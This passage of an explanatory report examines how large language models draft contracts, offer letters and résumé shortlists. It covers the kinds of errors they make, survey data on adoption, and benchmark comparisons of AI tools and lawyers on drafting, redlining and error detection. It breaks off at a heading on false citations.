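# Large language models in legal drafting and hiring work: accuracy, review and liability

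## The documents, the people who prepare them and what a model does

A large language model is a program trained on text that writes a likely continuation of the text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind, and legal publishers and human resources (HR) software companies sell tools built on the same technology. Lawyers, paralegals and HR staff use these models to draft contracts and offer letters and to sort job applications. Much of this work is easy to hand to a model because it consists of reading and writing in set forms. It also has legal effects, so a mistake can cause somebody to lose money or a job.

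### Who prepares each document and who signs it

To draft a contract, a lawyer or a paralegal (a person without a law licence who does legal work under a lawyer's supervision) usually starts from the firm's template or the papers from a similar deal, changes the names, prices and dates, and adds or removes clauses to match what the client has agreed. The supervising lawyer, who is responsible for the paralegal's work, reads and approves the draft. The other side's lawyer then sends back a redline, a marked-up set of proposed changes, and the two sides trade versions until they agree. The parties themselves sign the finished contract, and a company does so through an officer with authority to bind it. But the lawyer signs a brief, the written argument that a party files in court.

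Paralegals do a large share of this preparation. The United States has 376,276 paralegal and legal assistant jobs, according to the *2024 National Utilization & Compensation Report* (2025) from NALA, the American paralegal association. About a third of paralegals work with two to five lawyers, while 12% support teams of 46 or more. A growing number of states also let paralegals take on tasks once reserved for lawyers, so the division between preparing a document and approving it is already changing for reasons unrelated to software.

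An offer letter goes through fewer steps. An HR staff member fills in a template with the salary, title, start date and benefits that the hiring manager has approved, a senior person signs it, and the candidate countersigns. In a small firm the owner may fill in and sign the letter alone, and often no lawyer reads it.

Résumé screening produces a shortlist of applicants. A recruiter or HR staff member compares each application with the job requirements and passes the promising ones to the hiring manager, who chooses whom to interview. Usually nobody signs the shortlist. Applicants left off it get a standard email or hear nothing, and nobody has a routine reason to review their applications again.

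### How a model produces a draft

The model works from one long stretch of text. That text holds the user's instructions ("draft a consultancy agreement under Texas law, six months, $8,000 a month"), any documents the user supplies, such as a template or a chain of emails, and standing instructions from the vendor, the company that supplies the model or the software around it. The software cuts all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text, until the draft is complete. If x is the input and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the draft, the probability of the whole draft is a product:

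p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. The developer first adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, including contracts and statutes. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Many products make a correct draft more likely by searching a legal database or the user's files and adding the results to the input before the model writes, and some also run the draft through several rounds of checking and revision.

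A language model produces likely text, which is not always correct. Most confidentiality clauses resemble one another, so a likely one is often serviceable. But whether a clause is valid can depend on matters that its wording does not reveal, such as which state's law governs, whether the legislature changed the rule last year, or what the parties agreed by telephone. Readers also lose a familiar clue, because a junior colleague's careless work tends to look careless, while a model's mistakes appear in clean, confident prose. In *Scaling up*, a report by LexisNexis, a legal publisher that sells AI tools, Bhavisa Patel of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland warns lawyers against treating AI-generated work as reliable because it looks polished.

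### Fabrication, omission and misfit

Errors in a draft fall into three groups, and a reader has to look for each in a different way.

Fabrication, which many people call hallucination, means that the model invents a statement, case or quotation and presents it as real. A well-known example is a citation to a court decision that does not exist. Citations have a regular form (two party names, a volume, a page, a year), and a model can fill in that form even when there is no such case. Anyone who looks up the case will find the error.

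Omissions are harder to see because nothing on the page is wrong. A clause that limits a company's liability may lack the usual exception for fraud, and only a reader who expects the exception will notice it is missing. The research group LegalBenchmarks.ai found a plainer example when it compared 13 AI tools with human lawyers on contract drafting, according to the legal technology site LawSites. One task required combining a template, a term sheet and emails, and some of the information about the parties was in a screenshot. Only the human lawyer extracted all of it, and every AI draft had incomplete or inaccurate company details. The tools were of the GPT-5 generation, now more than a year old, so the example is more useful as an illustration of omission than as evidence of how often current models omit things.

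A misfit is text that is genuine and complete but wrong for the case, because it contradicts the facts or because the governing law does not allow it. People produce misfits too. In the same comparison, one lawyer wrote "9%" in a clause that called for a 10% penalty, while all the AI tools got the figure right. Another task involved a penalty clause that might be unenforceable under New York law, which the AI tools flagged and the human lawyers did not. The fault there was in the request, so following it exactly would still produce a bad contract.

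### Drafts and commitments

How much any of these errors matters depends on when someone finds it. Correcting a draft only takes its author some time. A draft becomes a commitment, which binds or harms someone, when it is signed, sent or filed, even if the wording stays the same. From then on, correcting a contract or an offer requires the other party's consent, and correcting a brief requires a judge to allow it. A rejected applicant needs the employer to reconsider, which rarely happens.

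Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, build a theory of organisations on a similar distinction. They separate the place where a user asks for work and software routes it from the place where evidence, review, signoff and responsibility sit. AI agents, which can assemble a whole workflow from outside tools, make the work easy to move. Responsibility moves with it only if the output is easy to check and the organisation can pass responsibility for it to someone else. Where either condition fails, they expect the organisation to keep control of review and signoff. Legal work is one of their mixed cases, in which a firm might open its drafting to outside tools but keep control of its filed legal commitments.

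The paper supports the theory with illustrations rather than measurements. The theory describes contracts and briefs well enough, but it fits résumé screens less well. A rejection is hard to check because nobody observes how the applicant would have done in the job, yet it is the only one of the four commitments that commonly goes out unsigned.

### One hire, from advert to signed letter

Suppose a furniture maker in California with twelve employees needs a bookkeeper. The owner types three lines about the job into a model and asks for an advert. The draft requires a bachelor's degree, as many such adverts do, and the owner, who does not care about degrees, deletes the line. Ninety people apply. The owner uploads the résumés and asks for the best eight, and the model returns eight names with a sentence on each. In one sentence, it fabricates an accounting certificate that the applicant's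 résumé does not mention. The owner invites the eight to interviews and sends the other 82 a standard refusal. Those refusals are commitments, and the owner has sent them before anyone with legal or HR training has looked at anything.

After the interviews, the owner asks for an offer letter at $62,000 a year. The draft looks professional but has two faults. It doesn't say that the offer depends on a reference check (an omission), and it bars the bookkeeper from working for a competitor for a year after leaving (a misfit). That restriction is common in American employment letters, but California law voids it in nearly all cases. The owner can fix each fault in a minute before sending the letter. If the letter goes out unchanged, the candidate signs it, gives notice at the old job, and holds an unconditional offer with an unlawful clause.

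Discrimination law is also relevant to the 82 refusals. United States law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, such as race, sex or religion. The owner would commit it by telling the model to prefer men.

Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice excludes members of a protected group at a higher rate without a sufficient job-related reason. A rule that rejects every applicant with a two-year gap in employment could do this to women, even if the employer never considered sex.

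The instruction "Pick the best eight" is also a hiring rule, though a vague one, and it exists only in a chat window. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when an organisation's rules move into informal instructions with no owner, version history or record of tests. Hiring laws apply whether a person or a program sorts the applicants, and an employer who has to explain a rejection under those laws may be unable to reconstruct the rule.

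### How many people use models for this work

Lawyers now commonly use AI. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 700 lawyers, 83% of whom use AI at work. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of Texas attorneys use it, up from 30% two years earlier. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of attorneys at law firms use AI at least weekly, and that the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. In Britain, LexisNexis surveyed 543 legal professionals in mid-2026 and found that 94% use AI.

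Differences in the questions and in who chose to answer a survey about AI probably explain part of the spread from 62% to 94%. The Texas figure deserves some extra weight because it comes from a professional body that sells no legal software and can be compared with an earlier survey.

Legal professionals also use AI for tasks other than drafting. Legal research was the most common use in Texas, at 53% of users. Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* (2026), which appears to report the LexisNexis survey, gives 69% for research and 53% for drafting. In a study of 1,302 people who graduated from 26 American law schools in 2022, 96% had not used AI tools in law school (ABA Journal, 2026).

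The nearest figure for paralegals comes from a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am in autumn 2025. Partners made up 47% of respondents and paralegals 24%, and most respondents worked alone or in firms of two to five lawyers. LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that 69% of all respondents used general-purpose generative AI for work, up from 31% a year before, and that 43% of those users drafted documents with it. But 54% of respondents said that their firm offered no training in responsible use and planned none, and only 9% had a written policy that the firm enforced. Legal Support Network's *Unapproved AI use in UK law firms exposed after landmark ruling* (2026) reports that 59% of 200 British solicitors, legal executives and paralegals admitted to using unapproved AI tools for client work.

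HR departments report less AI use. SHRM, the American professional association for HR staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39% of HR functions used AI and 27% of organisations used it in recruiting. (SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) AI use was much more common at employers with at least 5,000 staff (60%) than at those with fewer than 100 (33%). These figures cover all kinds of AI, including résumé parsers and interview schedulers that don't need a language model. Individual managers report far more use. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (2026) describes a survey by Resume Genius, a résumé company, in which nearly 80% of about 1,000 hiring managers used AI. Part of the gap may come from managers who, like the furniture maker, use a chatbot without any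 decision by an HR department.

### What "substitute" can mean

Whether a model can substitute for a lawyer, a paralegal or a recruiter depends on which part of the job it takes over. In the most modest form of substitution, the model writes the first draft, and a person still reads, corrects and signs it. This is already routine, and the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) describes many firms where lawyers or staff use AI for a first pass.

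When a model replaces the reviewer, its output takes effect without a person checking it. The clearest examples are in hiring. In the Resume Genius survey, 19% of managers said AI screens out some candidates under rules that people set, and 6% said it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review.

A model replaces the professional altogether when a client or employer who would have paid for a lawyer, paralegal or recruiter no longer does. The furniture maker might never have hired a lawyer for a bookkeeper's offer letter, in which case the model replaced a downloaded template. Inside a law firm, rules requiring a licensed lawyer to supervise the work limit how far this replacement can go. In the 8am survey, 39% of respondents expected fewer paralegal or support roles and 22% expected more. Among HR professionals whose organisations had deployed AI, SHRM found that 7% had seen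 some job displacement and 39% had seen responsibilities shift.

Evidence for one of these meanings is not evidence for the others. If a model writes a better indemnity clause than the average lawyer, that is a reason to let it write first drafts. Justifying the removal of the reviewer would take evidence about how many errors would then go through and how much harm they would do. Doing without the professional would also require someone else to get the facts from the client, notice when the client has asked for the wrong document, and take responsibility for the result.

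## Drafting a contract from instructions

A model can turn a three-line request into a ten-page contract that looks finished. The request specifies only a few of the terms, and the model fills in the rest with likely wording. When that wording is wrong for the deal, it is usually because the drafter left open something they could have decided beforehand.

Suppose a paralegal at a group of dental clinics has to prepare a contract to buy a booking system from a small software company. The system will hold patient records, and the clinics will pay $60,000 for one year, in monthly instalments of $5,000.

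### Before the model writes

The paralegal begins with a term sheet listing what the two sides have agreed: the parties' legal names, the price, the start date, what the software must do and how either side can end the deal. Some items will be missing. If nobody has discussed how much notice the clinics must give to cancel, the paralegal can ask them or tell the model to leave a blank in square brackets. Otherwise the model may well fill in thirty days, because that figure is common in contracts, and readers of the draft can't tell that it is a guess.

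Models seem to follow a term sheet more reliably than they identify what is missing from it. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a small model specialised in Japanese law wrote whole contracts from term sheets and scored 0.829 out of 1 when a grader compared each draft with the sheet, row by row. When the same model had to list the client's risks in single clauses proposed by the other side and suggest a fix, it covered only 24% of the points on checklists drawn from official commentary. The two scores measure different things and come from one small model, so the exact gap means little. Still, the results are a reason to write the protections a client needs into the term sheet instead of relying on the model to add them.

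The clinics' law firm may have a template for software purchases, or a clause library, which stores approved versions of single clauses. If the model works from one of these, the paralegal can compare the draft with the original and concentrate on what changed. Otherwise, the paralegal has to read every sentence equally carefully. The clauses may also use inconsistent terms, so that one protects "Customer Data" while the definitions describe "Client Information". A template can carry the last deal's terms into this one, so the paralegal should tell the model which parts to replace and to leave the rest alone.

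The instructions should name the governing law even when it seems obvious. If they don't name a state, the model will assume one or write something vague. A clause that is valid in one state can be void in another, as with the bookkeeper's non-compete, and such differences are common in employment contracts. The instructions should also describe the type of business, because some rules depend on it. For example, American health-privacy law requires clinics to have a specific written agreement with a company that handles patient records for them. A request for "a software contract" that never mentions patients could easily produce a draft without that agreement.

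The paralegal also needs to tell the model which side it is drafting for. Software companies publish thousands of sets of standard terms, so a draft that follows the usual wording will probably favour the seller. Naming the client may not be enough. *Artificial Incompetence?* (2026), a student note in the *Southern California Law Review*, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT advised invented clients on a standard commercial lease. It recommended renegotiation less often, and asked for less, when the client was an individual than when the client was a company or a nonprofit. The evidence is limited to one experiment with one chatbot and one lease, but it takes little effort for the paralegal to state what the clinics want and which points they will and won't give up.

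The paralegal should supply the supporting documents as readable text when asking for the draft. All the AI tools in the LegalBenchmarks.ai comparison made mistakes with a screenshot, and typing a screenshot's contents into the term sheet avoids these. It also helps to ask for a separate list of every assumption the model made and every item it could not find. The list may be incomplete, but without it the paralegal has to work out from the draft alone which terms came from the client.

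Revision goes better with narrow instructions, such as "in clause 9, except data breaches from the cap and change nothing else". A request to "make this stronger" lets the model rewrite clauses that the two sides have already settled, and the paralegal may miss the change without comparing the two versions. The draft then gets a final proofreading and goes for approval to the supervising lawyer, who may face a malpractice claim over a defect that gets through.

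### What a missing exception costs

A limit on liability, or cap, sets the most that one side can recover from the other. Drafters usually add carve-outs, which are exceptions for losses that the cap should not apply to. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) quotes a cap from a model's draft: "provider liability shall not exceed fees paid under this agreement". The sentence is clear and grammatical, but it has no carve-outs for fraud, breach of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property.

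If the clinics' contract contained that sentence and the software company carelessly exposed the patient records, the clinics might spend $900,000 on lawyers, notices to patients and repairs. If they had already paid the full year's fees, they could recover at most $60,000 and would have to bear the other $840,000. Because the cap is limited to "fees paid", it would be only $15,000 if the leak happened after three monthly instalments.

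A carve-out for data breaches removes the limit, so the clinics can claim the whole $900,000. They still have to prove the loss, and the software company needs the money or insurance to pay. Companies often compromise on a separate, higher cap for data breaches. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a negotiation exercise in which the other side asks for data-breach liability above the general cap and unlimited liability for infringement and wilful misconduct. In the table, the higher cap is five times the annual fee.

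| Term in the contract | Clinics can claim | Clinics bear |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at fees paid, breach after three months | $15,000 | $885,000 |
| Cap at fees paid, breach after all fees are in | $60,000 | $840,000 |
| Separate data-breach cap of five times the annual fee | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Data breaches excepted from the cap | $900,000 | $0 |

The carve-out has to cover the clinics' loss. An exception for fraud would not help them, because carelessness is not fraud, and whether an exception for breach of confidentiality covers a hacked server depends on how the contract defines confidentiality. Statute or public policy sometimes overrides a cap, but the clinics might have to sue to find out. The software company's lawyer would see nothing wrong with the original sentence, because unlimited liability on a $60,000 sale could bankrupt a small firm. Whether the clause is a defect therefore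 depends on whether the draft is for the customer or the seller.

### Grading a clause by its worst defect

An omission like this can disappear in an average score. Narayanan and Singh therefore grade each clause on nine dimensions, among them legal soundness, completeness, risk allocation and formal drafting quality, and keep only the worst result. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a low score is good. Level 1 means ready for use, level 2 generally safe, level 3 ambiguous or risky, level 4 problematic or possibly unenforceable, and level 5 dangerous or likely to end in litigation. If s_d(x) is the score of clause x on dimension d, the rating is

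R(x) = max s_d(x), taken over all nine dimensions.

A cap without carve-outs might score 1 on eight dimensions and 4 on risk allocation. Its average is (8 × 1 + 4) / 9 = 1.33, which looks close to perfect, but its rating is 4 because the maximum-severity rule uses the worst score. A clumsy clause that scores 2 on every dimension has a worse average, 2.00, but gets a better rating of 2. Because clumsy wording rarely costs a client $840,000, a lawyer would also rank the second clause higher.

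The study covers 22 types of clause, from confidentiality to waiver, in contracts between businesses, with consumers and with government bodies. Each request to a model targeted one of 34 ways a clause can fail. The paper gives two totals for the number of clauses, 8,956 and 8,869, and the percentages here use the smaller one. Of those clauses, 23.9% were rated level 1, 16.8% level 2, 36.3% level 3 and 22.9% level 4. Only seven were rated level 5.

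| Model | Level 1 | Levels 4–5 | Levels 4–5, business | Levels 4–5, consumer | Levels 4–5, government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% | 25.1% | 29.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% | 22.8% | 31.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% | 25.7% | 32.9% | 24.8% |

Consumer contracts were the hardest overall. The models tended to shift too much risk onto the consumer, with broad disclaimers and rights to change the terms at will, which consumer-protection law may not allow. In contracts between businesses, the models struggled mostly with clauses on intellectual property, indemnity, liability, service outages and termination. They did best on fitting the scenario, internal coherence and formal drafting. These strengths can mislead a hurried reader, because a clause can have all three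 and still lack the legal details it needs. For example, one clause from Qwen provided that "disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties" but named no governing law, court or arbitration procedure.

These figures come from four small, cheap models suited to high-volume work, not from the best models available. The requests were also designed to test known weak points, so the failure rates are probably higher than ordinary requests would produce.

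The grading is also open to doubt, because three models did it and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was itself being tested. Each grader scored the clause, the three then ranked one another's assessments without knowing whose they were, and the top-ranked assessment supplied the score. Gemini's own clauses came last on level 1, so it does not seem to have favoured itself. People reviewed about a tenth of the output. Grading errors matter more under the maximum-severity rule, because one mistaken 4 decides the rating. If graders wrongly gave a 4 on just 3% of scores, independently across the nine dimensions, then 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%, of flawless clauses would be rated 4. The true rate of false alarms must be lower than that, because the same graders rated only 12.8% of GPT-5.4 Nano's clauses 4 or 5.

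Models can also grade too leniently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models sat a Polish legal qualifying exam, and GPT-4o marked the written work far more generously than the human examiners did, especially on use of legal provisions and logical flow. The ranking of the four drafting models, and the finding that their clauses were more readable than protective, are therefore safer to rely on than any single percentage.

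### First drafts by AI tools and by lawyers

Narayanan and Singh did not ask lawyers to write the same clauses, but in a September 2025 study LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 drafting tasks to both 13 AI tools and a group of in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. Practising lawyers supplied the tasks, which ranged from standard clauses to complex commercial arrangements.

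*How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*, by HumanSignal, whose software handled the grading, defines a reliable draft as one that follows the instructions without unstated assumptions, states the facts correctly and applies the right legal principles. Two models judged every draft, and lawyers made spot checks and decided the cases where the models disagreed.

The lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time, and LawSites gives the average for the AI tools as 57%. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3% and the best lawyer 70%, while the weakest tool reached 44%. The headline comparison of 73.3% with 56.7% is therefore between the best of 13 tools and the lawyers' average. The best tool produced only one more reliable draft than the best lawyer across 30 tasks, 22 compared with 21.

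The tools and the lawyers differed more clearly in speed, with the tools taking seconds per task and the lawyers nearly 13 minutes. The tools also copied routine details more consistently, and it was a lawyer who made the "9%" mistake.

In tasks with high legal risk, tools made for lawyers gave explicit warnings in 83% of drafts, general-purpose tools in 55%, and the lawyers in none. The difference may partly reflect how the lawyers understood the task. An experienced lawyer asked for a clause may write it and keep any doubts for a conversation with the client, while many AI products routinely add warnings. The tools' warnings are useful either way, particularly to a user without a lawyer.

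Products built for lawyers were no more reliable than general ones (57.6% against 58.3%). Their advantage was practical, since two-thirds work inside Microsoft Word and some store templates and clauses. According to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers*, lawyers who used AI produced reliable drafts 61.5% of the time, more often than lawyers alone but less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

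The study included few human drafts for comparison. It assessed 450 drafts, or 15 per task, so there were at most two human drafts of each document if every tool attempted every task. The tasks were of junior to mid-level difficulty, and some vendors withdrew or asked for anonymity, which may have removed weak results. National Law Review's *Behind the 97%* (2025) questions the survey method behind the same report's claim that 97% of lawyers use generative AI for legal work, but does not criticize the drafting test. The age of the tools probably matters most, since newer models could well do better on the same tasks.

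### Answering the other side's changes

After the clinics send their draft, the software company's lawyer returns a redline. The paralegal then has to decide which edits to accept, which to resist and how to word a reply.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, found in its *Legal AI Report* of February 2025 that lawyers were much better than AI tools at redlining. The lawyers, who did not know they were part of a study, passed 79.7% of the checks, while Vincent AI passed 53.6%. The report gives two figures for Harvey's assistant, 65.0% in its results table and 59.4% in its text. The lower figure fits the stated method better, because it equals 41 of the 69 checks and no whole number of checks gives 65.0%.

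Vincent AI and Harvey's assistant did well when the user pasted in a clause and a standard to compare it with, but badly with a formatted document that already contained marked changes. When asked what had changed in a licence agreement, Vincent AI could not tell old text from new, and Harvey's assistant found the one real change but also reported several that did not exist. When a task required several adjustments to a clause, the tools mostly pasted in the standard wording. The redlining part of the Vals AI test had only 20 questions, a model graded the answers, and the test used the vendors' general assistants instead of their dedicated redlining features. Some of the failures came from difficulty reading a file format, which later software could fix without any improvement in legal judgment.

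RedlineBench, a 2026 test, uses newer models and a more realistic task. Crosby, a law firm that uses AI to handle contracts, and micro1, which supplies AI training data, created the test, and both have a commercial interest in the subject. Lawyers played out three negotiations over business software, each in four turns. A model then took over at a given turn. It received the contract, the earlier edits and its client's negotiating instructions, and edited the document directly. Three models judged the result against criteria that the lawyers had written for their own edits.

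| | Overall score | Score on the opening turn | Average length of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 510 characters |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 318 characters |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 518 characters |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 464 characters |
| Lawyers | – | – | 101 characters |

All four models did worst on the opening turn, when the contract had no markup and they had to choose which issues to raise. Lawyers agreed with one another most on that turn, so differences of taste do not explain the low scores. From the second turn on, with the disputed points already marked, most scores were between 50% and 60%. The models also scored lower when they acted for the small software seller than for its large customer. The seller has less bargaining power and has to protect itself without losing the deal.

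The models accepted too many of the other side's edits. They met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting an edit, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting one. If the software company struck out the clinics' data-breach exception, a model replying for the clinics might well leave it out. Part of this may be due to inactivity more than a tendency to agree, since a model that leaves an edit alone has in effect accepted it. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 11 changes per task, while the lawyers made about 30.

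Lawyers tended to change a few words at a time, while the models replaced long passages. The other side then has to reread the whole passage to find out what changed.

The lawyers' own edits supplied the answer key, and the results include no score for a second lawyer who attempted the same turn without seeing those edits. Such a lawyer would surely fall short of 100%, perhaps by a lot, so a score of 50% does not mean that a model is half as good as a lawyer. The opening-turn result is less affected because the lawyers agreed on that turn. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the scores may already be out of date.

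Other vendor-run tests add little evidence about how good the current models are. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) compares the company's own product with general models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and reports how often a model judge preferred LegalOn's review. A post by Grupen and colleagues, who work for Harvey, announces 500 contracting tasks but gives no scores. Their grading rule resembles the maximum-severity rule, in that an AI agent fails a task if it misses a single required edit or warning. If each task had ten such points and an agent handled each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 60% of the tasks (0.95¹⁰).

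### Whether models already write the better first draft

The case for the models is fairly strong compared with a typical human first draft. In the LegalBenchmarks.ai study, the average tool matched experienced in-house lawyers and worked in seconds, using software that is now old. Many people who need a contract, like the furniture maker, would otherwise download a form or write the contract themselves.

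In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 American law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind contract law students ask after class and answered one another's. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers. They preferred a model's answer to a colleague's 75.33% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers.

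Julian Nyarko, one of the co-authors, says in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that the professors could not do any research before answering, and that the models' answers were longer and covered more exceptions. Length and other surface features explained part of the preference for the models' answers, but a sizable gap remained after the researchers allowed for them. Knowing the exceptions to a rule is useful when drafting, but writing a short answer for a student involves no client, opposing side or deal, so the study is better evidence about legal knowledge than about drafting contracts.

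The counterargument is that drafting takes commercial judgment, because a contract can follow every instruction and still give away the term that matters most to the client. In the LegalBenchmarks.ai tasks, lawyers were better than the models at working out what the client meant, combining several sources and avoiding needless concessions to the other side. RedlineBench found much the same weakness in later models, which could respond to a dispute but were poor at choosing which disputes to start.

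Neither side can settle the argument with a score, because there is no agreed measure of a good contract. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *There is no free benchmark* that two fair tests can disagree because their designers value different things. Nyarko adds that lawyers have little hard data on which clauses lead to losses, so they rely on experience to decide what to fight for. Stanford's researchers also compared grading legal work by checklist with grading it by experts' overall preferences, and found that preferences worked much better for high-value tasks. If that holds for contracts generally, checklist tests may miss some of what makes a draft good, whether a lawyer or a model wrote it.

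On this evidence, a model is a reasonable choice for writing the first draft of a routine contract once someone has settled the terms. The case for letting the model choose the terms is much weaker. The clinics' paralegal can ask for a data-breach exception and expect a usable clause. But whether the clinics should give up a discount to get the exception depends on how likely a leak is and how large a loss they could survive, which their lawyer has to learn from them.

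## Checking a draft for errors and false citations

The clinics' paralegal now has a complete draft of the booking-system contract. Checking it means first comparing it with the papers that record the deal, then comparing its clauses with one another, and finally comparing it with the law. The early checks are quick and need little legal judgment, so it makes sense to finish them before a lawyer spends time on the rest.

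### Names, dates and sums

The paralegal checks that each party's legal name, each date and each sum in the term sheet appears in the draft. The paralegal then traces every name and figure in the draft back to its source, which catches terms that the model added, such as thirty days' notice that nobody agreed to. The sums also have to be consistent. If the price is $60,000, payable in instalments of $5,000, a draft with eleven payment dates contains an error because there should be twelve.

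Units need to be checked as carefully as numbers. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a test of error detection in financial documents, includes a water project with a planned duration of "180 hours" instead of 180 calendar days. A reviewer who compared only the numbers would miss this error.

None of these checks will reveal a mistake in the term sheet. If the term sheet names the seller's parent company but a subsidiary owns the software, a draft that follows it accurately will also name the wrong company. The state's business register can show that a company exists, but only someone who knows the deal can confirm that it is the right one.

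### Terms, cross-references and conflicts

Contracts give certain words a fixed meaning and usually capitalise them. The paralegal lists the definitions and searches the draft for every capitalised term, which would expose "Client Information" in a contract that defines only "Customer Data". The search can't show that a definition is too narrow. If "Customer Data" covers medical records but not appointment times, the draft can use the term consistently and still leave appointment times unprotected.

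To check cross-references, the paralegal has to read each clause the draft refers to. Suppose clause 9 caps liability "except as stated in clause 12", and a late insertion has moved the exceptions to clause 13. Software can flag a reference to a clause that doesn't exist, but clause 12 still exists, so only a reader will notice that it now deals with postal addresses.

Conflicts between clauses are harder to find because each clause can look fine by itself. It helps to read the draft by subject, such as everything on termination, then everything on payment. One clause may let the clinics cancel on thirty days' notice while another commits them to the full year. The reviewer can't tell from the draft which one the parties meant, so they have to ask the client.

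Lawyers call this final sweep for internal errors "scrubbing", and it looks ideal for a model. *ContractScrub* (2026), by Bang, Fielding and colleagues, is the first benchmark for this task and uses real commercial agreements from public filings. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson*, a paper from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, that nine lawyers with at least eight years' practice marked the errors already in 44 contracts and then inserted more, so that each type appeared often enough to measure. A model receives a whole contract and one category of error, such as wrong cross-references, and has to list every instance with its location.

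The main score is recall, the share of the listed items that the model finds, averaged over nine categories. These are the results that Chen and colleagues give for eight of the twelve models they compared:

| Model | Recall |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 56.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 40.9% |
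| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% |

Recall on actual errors may be a little lower. In one of the nine categories, the model only has to list the defined terms, which is easier than finding faults. If GPT-5.4 listed them all, its average on the other eight categories would be (9 × 65.4 − 100) / 8, or 61.1%. The 44 contracts contain 1,509 errors, about 34 each, so a model that found 65% of them would miss about 12 per contract. Real drafts probably have fewer errors, because the lawyers added some of the errors in these contracts on purpose.

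The table does not show how many false alarms the models raised. The benchmark also measures precision, the share of a model's warnings that point to real errors, but Chen and colleagues report only recall in their comparison. They treat recall as more important because a lawyer can dismiss a false warning quickly, while a missed error may be expensive. That is reasonable unless there are many false warnings. If a model found 20 real errors at a precision of 20%, the paralegal would have to read 100 warnings and might start dismissing them without checking.

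### Missing clauses and governing law

The paralegal next looks for what the draft has left out. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) writes that a reader can check errors of commission against a source but can find errors of omission only by redoing the work. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch omissions even in principle.

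The paralegal can find some omissions in a contract by checking it against a list of the clauses that a software purchase usually needs (data protection, exceptions to the liability cap, return of records at the end). The list covers only what its author thought of, so it won't include a clause that these particular clinics need, perhaps because they plan to merge next year.

A model can also go through the list, but if it answers that a clause is missing, someone needs to check that too. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on 41 kinds of contract risk and separately measured how often they wrongly answered "no related clause", an error it calls laziness. If a model wrongly gives this answer about the data-breach exception, the paralegal could add a second exception that conflicts with the first.

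Models do less well without a list of points to check. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, the small specialised model covered 24% of the points on official Japanese checklists, while Claude Opus covered 47.5%. The small model's developers had tried to close the gap by inserting one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party, into 322 otherwise sound clauses and training the model to find them. This training didn't carry over to the official checklists, which emphasise consequences particular to start-ups, such as the effect of a clause on a later sale of the company. Recognising how a clause could harm a particular client seems to require a different skill from finding familiar faults.

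To check the governing law, the paralegal first confirms that the draft names the agreed state and that no other clause assumes a different one. Somebody then has to look outside the contract to check whether that state's law allows each unusual clause. This is also the time to look up any statute the draft mentions. In one example from *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, a contract defines "basic medical insurance" by reference to China's rules on government investment instead of its social insurance law. Both laws are real, so confirming that the cited one exists would not reveal the mistake.

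### Where false citations come from

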